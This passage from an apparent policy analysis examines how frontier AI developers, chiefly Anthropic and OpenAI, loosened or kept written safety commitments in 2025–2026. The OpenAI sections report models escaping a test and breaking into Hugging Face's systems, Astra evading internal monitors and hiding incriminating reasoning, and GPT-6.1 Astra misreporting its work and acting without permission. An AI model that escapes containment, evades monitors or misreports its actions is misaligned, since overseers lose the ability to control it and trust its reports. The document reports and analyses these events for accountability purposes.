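Zhu calls a change "silent" if the developer's own account doesn't mention it, but anyone with both versions of the framework can still find it. There is also no comparison with other regulated documents, so it is unknown whether 64% is unusually high.

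### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. California asks a developer to explain why it changed its framework, and the EU Code calls for an explanation of how and why. A general description can satisfy both, even if it leaves out most of the individual changes.

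Zhu argues that a redline would meet the proposed duty automatically. Zhu tested how much redlines add by tracing Anthropic's April 2026 revision, which contained 61 commitments and five material changes. The redline marked all five changes, while the two written summaries that Anthropic published with it omitted two of them on the strict reading. But the redline also marked six purely editorial changes, and nothing Anthropic published gave the direction of two of the material changes. A long redline could bury an important change among dozens of corrections, so a list would be more useful to most readers.

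Anthropic goes slightly beyond the law in its Frontier Compliance Framework by promising a changelog as well as a justification. The changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But Anthropic had removed the first three from its website by the time Zhu collected the documents, so readers couldn't check the changelog against them.

This suggests an even simpler rule, requiring developers to keep every old version online. Anyone could then produce a redline in seconds, and a language model could pick out the changes that matter, much as Claude did for Zhu. Outsiders could also use the archive to check the list required by the other rule, in which the developer would have to state the direction of each change and would risk a penalty for misleading people. Developers could still weaken a commitment openly under both rules, but doing so would be more embarrassing.

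### Scores for frameworks and companies

Zhu measured how frameworks changed, but not how strong they were to begin with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A framework that combined every developer's best practices would have scored 54%.

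These scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding for such a young field. The wording of the frameworks is a bigger concern for anyone relying on a transparency law. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say. A law that requires developers to follow such frameworks therefore commits them to little. Several developers also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, although few developers had revised their frameworks by then.

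In Wang and colleagues' study of the White House pledges, companies scored 53% on average. The top six, each with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. These leading developers may have taken their pledges more seriously, or they may publish more about everything they do. The study can't distinguish the two because it used only what companies themselves had published.

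Disclosure also seems to have declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators, ranging from training data and energy use to risk evaluations. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Among companies scored in both years, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2.

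A good part of that fall may come from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several existing ones harder to satisfy, and included new companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. The way the researchers gathered information also changed. In 2023 they used only public information, and the average score was 37. In 2024 companies submitted reports, many of which revealed new facts, and the average rose to 58. In 2025 the researchers had to find the information themselves for six of the thirteen companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. Some of the decline is real, though. For instance, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

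Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that a company's transparency depends mainly on how much it chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. That would weaken the claim that competition pushes all developers in the same direction. But incentives also differ between businesses. The top three scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other companies, whose purchasing departments may well demand documentation that ordinary chatbot users don't. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one, which looks like an industry-wide incentive.

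The most recent scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. On a scale where an A is 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five scored below 1, with Mistral last at 0.33.

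The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous level. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B−. Because the grades measure how good a framework is now rather than how much it has changed, they are a poor guide to which companies have kept their word.

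Changes in grades between editions aren't a much better guide. Since the previous edition in December 2025, Anthropic's overall grade had stayed the same, Meta's had risen, and OpenAI's and xAI's had fallen. But the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer, and each reviewer chooses how to weight the indicators. xAI also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition, so some of its fall could be due to the missing response rather than worse safety work. The grades also take political positions into account, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe.

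Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index to suggest that the voluntary system had begun eroding before governments had a durable replacement. That is a fair description of the written pledges. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further, saying on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Some revised frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals lack comparable ones, but this doesn't show that anyone is planning a less safe release.

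### Where the studies agree, and what they can't see

The studies of safety frameworks agree that developers have loosened some of their most important written commitments and that the remaining wording leaves them a lot of discretion. This finding is convincing because anyone can check it against the published texts. But the studies are not fully independent of related work or of one another. The Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI, the organisation behind Stelling and colleagues' study. Zhu drew some calibration examples from that study. Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and the two projects have two authors in common.

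None of the studies can show whether safety practice got worse. For example, Zhu coded OpenAI's promise of access for outside researchers as silently weakened in April 2025. A little over a year later, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company worked with a wide range of external testers. Neither study tracked the amount of outside testing over time, so OpenAI may have kept up the practice after loosening the promise, or it may have done less than before but still more than its rivals.

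A company's practices can also change while its framework stays the same. If a company left its framework alone but gave its evaluators half as much time, Zhu would record no change. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true.

The studies also can't establish why a commitment changed. The 230 weakenings Zhu counted could include responses to competitors, corrections of bad rules, lawyers' caution about the new penalties, and plain redrafting, and the method counts them all alike. Researchers would need internal records to separate these causes, such as testing schedules and the reasons managers gave for shortening them. Companies rarely publish such records, though the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 may see some of them.

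## Anthropic's policy and its dropped pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its RSP and dropped its promise to stop training or releasing models if it couldn't make them safe enough. That promise mattered far more than most of the weakened commitments in Zhu's counts. Anthropic had argued that SB 53 would keep developers from quietly abandoning their commitments, so its own policy is the hardest single case to reconcile with that argument.

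### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first RSP included a procedure for deciding when to pause. Anthropic would test a model whenever its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch later improvements. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous.

If a model set off a warning and the safeguards for the next safety level weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test had been too sensitive, the company would write a better one and update the policy before continuing. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the security measures for that level were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down its weights, and executives would consider deleting them.

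Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the UK government, calls the pause commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy.

Anthropic allowed itself one exception, which was that it might substantially loosen the policy in an "extreme emergency". This could apply, for example, if a rogue state was scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Ordinary competition did not qualify. Anthropic would loosen the policy only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

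The board could amend any of this after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. Anthropic expected most amendments to be small.

### How the exceptions grew

Thirteen months later, in version 2.0, Anthropic made it much easier to justify an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, compares the two clauses. The earlier clause had required something like a rogue state to justify an exception. Under the new one, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate the risk.

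Anthropic also made this change fairly quietly. Its changelog for version 2.0 describes eleven notable changes, and the wider competitor clause isn't among them.

Some of the other changes in version 2.0 followed lapses in practice. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some tests without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and tests in one area weren't designed to give the promised safety margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then relaxed two of the rules it had missed, extending the interval between tests from three months to six and dropping the fixed safety margin. It said the three-month interval had led to rushed testing, which is plausible. Still, Anthropic had fallen short of both rules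 before it changed them, and outsiders know this only because Anthropic disclosed it.

In version 2.1 of its policy (March 2025), Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. It disclosed the change in the policy's changelog, but the summary on its website mentions only the looser commitment that replaced the promise.

In version 2.2, which followed on 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote so that its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard no longer required it to stop sophisticated employees from stealing model weights. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that month.

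### What changed in version 3.0

Before February 2026, Anthropic described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. It removed that description in version 3.0.

Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security is the clearest example. For models that could dramatically speed up AI research, it recommends protection roughly in line with the research organisation RAND's Security Level 4, which, according to Williams and Freund, would protect model weights against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic had previously presented this kind of security as its own commitment, but it now says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to maintain its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological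 weapons.

Anthropic still promises to delay models in two cases, both of which depend on competitors. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as those able to compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if all competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own safeguards aren't yet as good as theirs. Neither promise would apply if even one competitor were close behind and couldn't make such an argument.

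Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to plan strong future safeguards by default, reserving the right to lower them if rivals didn't have them. Its default is now weaker safeguards, which it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic also removed a lower threshold, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but acknowledged that this was increasingly difficult to establish and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which the policy did not require.

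The main additions were two kinds of public document. One is the Risk Report, which Anthropic promised to publish every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. Each report must assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic defends a decision partly by arguing that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the report. The new RSP allows this kind of reasoning, which the original ruled out, as long as Anthropic discloses it.

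The other document, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists safety goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on. Anthropic does not consider them "hard commitments".

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026.

| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for AI research; states that Anthropic may pause even when no commitment requires it |
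| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewrites the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrows the threshold for AI research; requires Anthropic to disclose redactions; gives fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

None of these versions restored the pause commitment. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in cases that its commitments don't cover. That statement is reassuring about Anthropic's intentions, but any company could make it without having a safety policy.

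The changes to the AI research threshold matter because the threshold determines when a model counts as highly capable, and therefore when the remaining promises to delay apply. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. If AI did much of the research but overall progress stayed steady because other inputs had slowed, the model would not meet the second condition. Anthropic focuses on overall progress because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which seems fair, but this focus makes the threshold harder to reach.

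The weapons threshold became harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. A model must now substitute for scarce experts, whereas "significantly" helping a team used to be enough. But the weapons now need only be capable of harm comparable to that of COVID-19, while version 3.0 referred to harm far beyond it.

### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic credited the old policy with some successes. The prospect of having to meet the ASL-3 standard had pushed the company to build better filters against weapons misuse, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. But Anthropic gave three reasons why the policy had to change.

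One problem was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but it's difficult to persuade them with such unclear evidence.

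Anthropic also blamed the political climate, saying that governments had moved slowly and come to prioritise competitiveness and growth, and that safety had yet to win much support at the federal level.

Anthropic's remaining reason was that no company could meet the highest standards alone. RAND describes its Security Level 5, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible", and expects reaching it to require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

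In the new policy, Anthropic makes the argument about competition more directly, attributing the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

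### Karnofsky's case against strict promises

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it on somewhat different grounds. He thought the old policy was badly designed and the new one would reduce risk more, even if the politics had never changed. He denied that the change was a response to recent news about regulation, saying it had been clear for some time that strong regulation was unlikely. He also did not think the catastrophic risk from current models was high.

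Karnofsky mainly worried that strict promises distorted Anthropic's judgement. If the company concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would need security that could withstand attacks by governments. He thought it couldn't achieve this within the two years or so in which such models might arrive unless it paused or slowed down drastically. Everyone involved therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that the model was below the threshold. He didn't believe Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements, but he had felt this pressure.

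This is a good argument, and it applies to any policy under which a company both measures a danger and suffers if it finds one. The usual remedy is to have someone else measure the danger, but Anthropic mostly chose to make an unwelcome result less harmful to the company. Version 3.0 requires outside experts to review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version is significantly redacted. Karnofsky wanted more outside review sooner, but said few organisations had both the expertise and the independence for it.

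He also argued that promises can misdirect effort. The old policy had encouraged Anthropic to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights, possibly at the expense of more ordinary security improvements. He thought a company would achieve more with goals that were ambitious but achievable.

There is some early support for this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of its goals on 6 October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters and comparing it with the combined efforts of hundreds of outside bounty hunters. However, Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself. Meeting a goal that a company can easily reach is also weak evidence of what it would do when safety and speed conflict.

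Karnofsky doubted that a pause by Anthropic alone would do much good. He expected it to look alarmist and encourage competitors, some of whom would see it as an opportunity. He also predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. If he was right, Anthropic would never have paused under its original commitment.

### The people who had relied on the promise

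Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself to pause. He pointed out that the policy had always been open to revision and that the people who wrote it had discussed escape clauses from the beginning.

Many critics found this unsatisfying. One said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was a firm commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Others said people had chosen jobs, or decided whether to support Anthropic, partly based on the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of this.

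The promise to pause had also influenced the strategy of some people who worried about AI. They had wanted to campaign for an immediate slowdown, and conditional commitments offered a compromise in which companies would continue for now but stop if tests revealed a danger. Removing the pause took away the part of the compromise that mattered to those who had accepted it.

Critics also challenged Anthropic's explanation, arguing that ambiguous test results were foreseeable and that a company should raise the alarm as soon as it can no longer rule out a danger. They said that if competition made the promise impossible to keep, Anthropic should have been campaigning loudly for rules that would bind every developer. Anthropic partly did so in its federal plan of June 2026, four months after dropping the promise.

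Even some of the harshest critics preferred an open revision to a promise that Anthropic would break later. They objected to calling something a commitment when the company could change it as soon as it became inconvenient. Karnofsky wanted people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a promise was bad in itself. That approach is reasonable for most rules, but little enforces a voluntary promise except the anger of people who relied on it.

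Williams and Freund had a more mixed view. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would follow its example without adding anything in return. If Anthropic disclosed a high risk in a Risk Report and defended releasing the model anyway, that would attract far less attention than a pause.

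They became more positive as they examined the details. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they valued the new reporting on internal models. They concluded that it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it wouldn't follow. But they noted that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework", and that it could have made binding promises that would have demanded little of it, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

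### Erosion or correction

Much of the evidence fits both a story in which competition eroded Anthropic's commitments and one in which the company corrected a flawed policy.

| What happened | As erosion | As correction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cited the danger of pausing while others continued | The reason concerns competitors | One company's pause might not reduce the total risk |
| It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the month it first applied the safeguards | The promise shrank when it became costly | Anthropic's main concern was mass misuse, which doesn't depend on theft by employees |
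| It removed a research threshold two weeks after struggling to rule it out | The threshold might soon have applied | The threshold was too hard to measure |
| It kept its existing safeguards | It had found them affordable | It wasn't retreating from safety in general |
| Karnofsky began arguing for the rewrite in February 2025 | Competition was already a concern | No single rival's launch prompted it |

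Asking whether Anthropic would have made each change if it had no competitors helps to separate the two stories. It would probably have replaced the ambiguous thresholds and unreachable security standards anyway. The pause commitment is different, since Karnofsky himself allowed that slowing down might be right if Anthropic could be sure that others would do the same. Even his argument about distorted judgement depends partly on competition, because a pause does a developer much less harm if nobody else can use the time to overtake it.

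Dropping the pause commitment was also erosion by the test in Anthropic's 2023 footnote, even if it was the right decision. In 2026 Anthropic pointed to its competitors and didn't argue that the danger had fallen.

Anthropic weakened its written commitments, but there is much less evidence that its practice got worse. It had never invoked the pause commitment, and it kept its existing safeguards and continued to publish Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers unreleased models and lists the changes to the RSP since the previous report. Anthropic gave up a promise about how it would treat more dangerous models later, so any effect on practice might not appear until those models arrive.

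### What the law contributed

SB 53 didn't prevent the change, and it probably wasn't the reason Anthropic made the change public. The RSP is separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework, and Anthropic promises in the RSP to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect. That promise is stricter than California's rule, and Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a similar one. Even if the pause commitment had been in the Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic could lawfully have removed it by revising the framework.

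The commitment-device argument holds only in its narrowest form, which is that commitments can't be "abandoned quietly", as Anthropic had put it. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment openly, with a long explanation. It had widened the competitor clause much less openly in October 2024, before the law existed. This difference is weak evidence that the law made Anthropic more candid, because the removal of the best-known promise in the policy would have been hard to miss anyway, and Zhu found that Anthropic's explanation still left out many smaller changes.

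The timing fits poorly with the broader form of the argument. Karnofsky, a member of Anthropic's staff, began pressing for the rewrite seven months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. He had been arguing for months that Anthropic should give up its implied promise to pause when the company warned in September 2025 that labs would face growing incentives to cut back their safety programs. The warning was reasonable, and Anthropic became an example of what it had warned about, at least in its written commitments.

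The law may even have made it slightly harder to leave the old promise in the policy, because the ban on misleading statements makes it risky for a company to promise a pause it doesn't expect to carry out. Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky gave this as a reason for dropping the promise, and Karnofsky's campaign started too early for the law to have been the original cause. If the law did have this effect, the public now has a more accurate idea of what Anthropic would do, though it no longer has the promise.

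The forces that slowed the revision were internal. Karnofsky described a difficult process that took about a year, and the board had to approve the result. The prospect of angering employees and supporters may have contributed to the delay, but Anthropic still dropped the commitment.

### A delay without a promise

Nine months after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic announced something similar to a pause. In September, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow their improvement of AI, and gave the speed of recent progress as one of his reasons. On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation and described steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

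Anthropic's most striking step was to delay pretraining its next model, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time, so it postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the protection of its model weights and its alignment work. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

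This is close to what the 2023 policy called for when safeguards weren't ready, but the current RSP probably didn't require it. One of its two remaining promises to delay applies only when Anthropic is clearly ahead, and Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The other applies only when every relevant competitor has strong safeguards. The RSP may still have had some influence, because the Financial Times had reported earlier in November that Anthropic had activated part of it, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

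The delay counts against the simplest version of the erosion story, in which competition makes it impossible for developers to accept restraint that sets them back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and Anthropic accepted the delay even though no law or binding promise clearly required it. The delay also fits poorly with Karnofsky's prediction that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own, although he was talking about slowdowns based on a policy like the RSP.

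Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is much less than six weeks, probably in part because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Amodei still regards stopping or pausing AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

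A short delay can still be useful to the company that takes it, because the security work protects the model from the start of training. But outsiders don't know exactly what standard Anthropic is aiming for, so they can't tell in January whether Anthropic has met it. The 2023 policy required a pause for missing safeguards to last until they were in place, whereas the current one lets Anthropic resume training with the work unfinished, unless it is clearly ahead or all its relevant competitors have shown that they are more careful.

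## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI treated their own frameworks

Like Anthropic, OpenAI made its safety promises depend on its rivals. It added a competitor clause to its framework in April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its own. But in 2026 OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release over safety concerns. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta also have mixed records, though less dramatic ones.

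### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a December 2023 document, sets two main capability thresholds. A model with High capability would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and one with Critical capability could create an unprecedented danger. A competitor clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in an area such as cybersecurity if another developer's High or Critical model lacks comparable safeguards.

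OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The clause lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards but not abandon them, so it is narrower than early coverage suggested. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Keeping stronger safeguards than a rival is easy when the rival has almost none, so most of the protection comes from the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself. That condition makes some sense for misuse, since withholding a capability that criminals can get elsewhere protects few people. It makes less sense for a model that might escape control, because a rival's carelessness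 doesn't make OpenAI's own model safer.

OpenAI has promised to announce any use of the clause. None of its announcements about Astra, the first model it rated Critical, relies on the clause. But rivals' behaviour can also affect a release less conspicuously. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments". Because this is part of an ordinary release decision, it doesn't require a separate announcement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but may summarise or redact it.

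The clause weakened a written commitment, and OpenAI documented the role of competition in its own text. OpenAI published the clause even though no transparency law was in force.

Other changes in the same revision are harder to classify. Fortune reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" but would now release models rated High if they had suitable safeguards. However, the 2023 framework rated the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new one rates capability, so the same model could have been medium under the old system and High under the new one. The strength of the new commitment depends on how good the safeguards have to be, and the framework requires only that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis, concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment", partly because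 it doesn't specify the level of assurance required.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, and covered it in its usage policies instead. OpenAI said this was because persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critics such as thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that a framework should track risks long before they become that serious. Any link between this change and competition is only inferred.

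OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework had partly influenced its new criteria for choosing which risks to track. It also cited Anthropic's policy as a parallel for a stricter practice, requiring written reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. So publishing frameworks helps developers copy each other's narrower commitments as well as their stronger ones.

OpenAI's practice showed some signs of changing too. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". The reviews could be faster because of better tools or because of less care, and it isn't possible to tell which from their length alone.

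### When a model reached the Critical threshold

OpenAI's strongest promise was to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI sets that standard, so it can end the halt by deciding what the safeguards should be. A separate provision requires the safeguards to minimise the risk enough during development, but OpenAI also judges whether they do.

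The promise first became an issue in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted several experts who thought the models had reached the Critical level. OpenAI didn't say whether they had and pointed to its continuing review. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, conceded that the wording left room for dispute. One version of the threshold requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that these models had done so.

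OpenAI soon faced another test of the promise with a different model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, which it was preparing for release. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet new security requirements.

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later.

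Whether OpenAI kept the promise depends on how literally one reads it. Some Astra training continued under stricter controls throughout the slowdown, so OpenAI did not "halt further development" if that means a complete stop. But it made the formal rating only after strengthening the safeguards, and the text doesn't clearly require it to stop while it is still unsure.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. In mid-August it was still planning that update, and it rated Astra using the 2025 definition. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document because models were approaching thresholds mostly set in 2023. The company presented the rewrite as tightening its standards.

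OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI announced the slowdown days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down.

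OpenAI accepted a delay while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which is evidence against the strongest version of the erosion argument. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard their safety policies once they became inconvenient. Hermle and Leicht reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate safety commitments that reduced returns. However, OpenAI accepted the delay after a serious public failure, when carrying on as before would also have harmed the company.

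OpenAI's practice was weaker earlier in the summer. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had also dissolved its preparedness team in July, describing the move as streamlining before a possible share sale. That suggests commercial pressure, though not necessarily from rivals. The team's work may have continued elsewhere in the company.

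At launch, OpenAI disclosed a weakness in Astra's safeguards. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found Astra better behaved overall, but the model made monitoring less reliable, and monitoring was one of the main protections OpenAI had just added.

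### A cancelled release and tighter controls

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more capable than its predecessors but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. It also reported that the model sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model had fallen short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

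Neither problem is one of the framework's capability thresholds, but the framework lists a low level of deception among the evidence OpenAI could cite to show that a model is safe. The decision is therefore consistent with the framework's intent. It is also the opposite of erosion, because OpenAI gave up a more capable product that was days or weeks from launch. It is hard to know how much OpenAI gave up, because it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and expected its next models to be more capable than the one it cancelled.

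OpenAI announced other improvements that autumn. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the cancellation, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI was therefore expanding outside researchers' access in practice, after weakening its written promise of access in April 2025.

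OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes how the company now handles a model from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection. It can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop and is trying to reduce that delay to zero.

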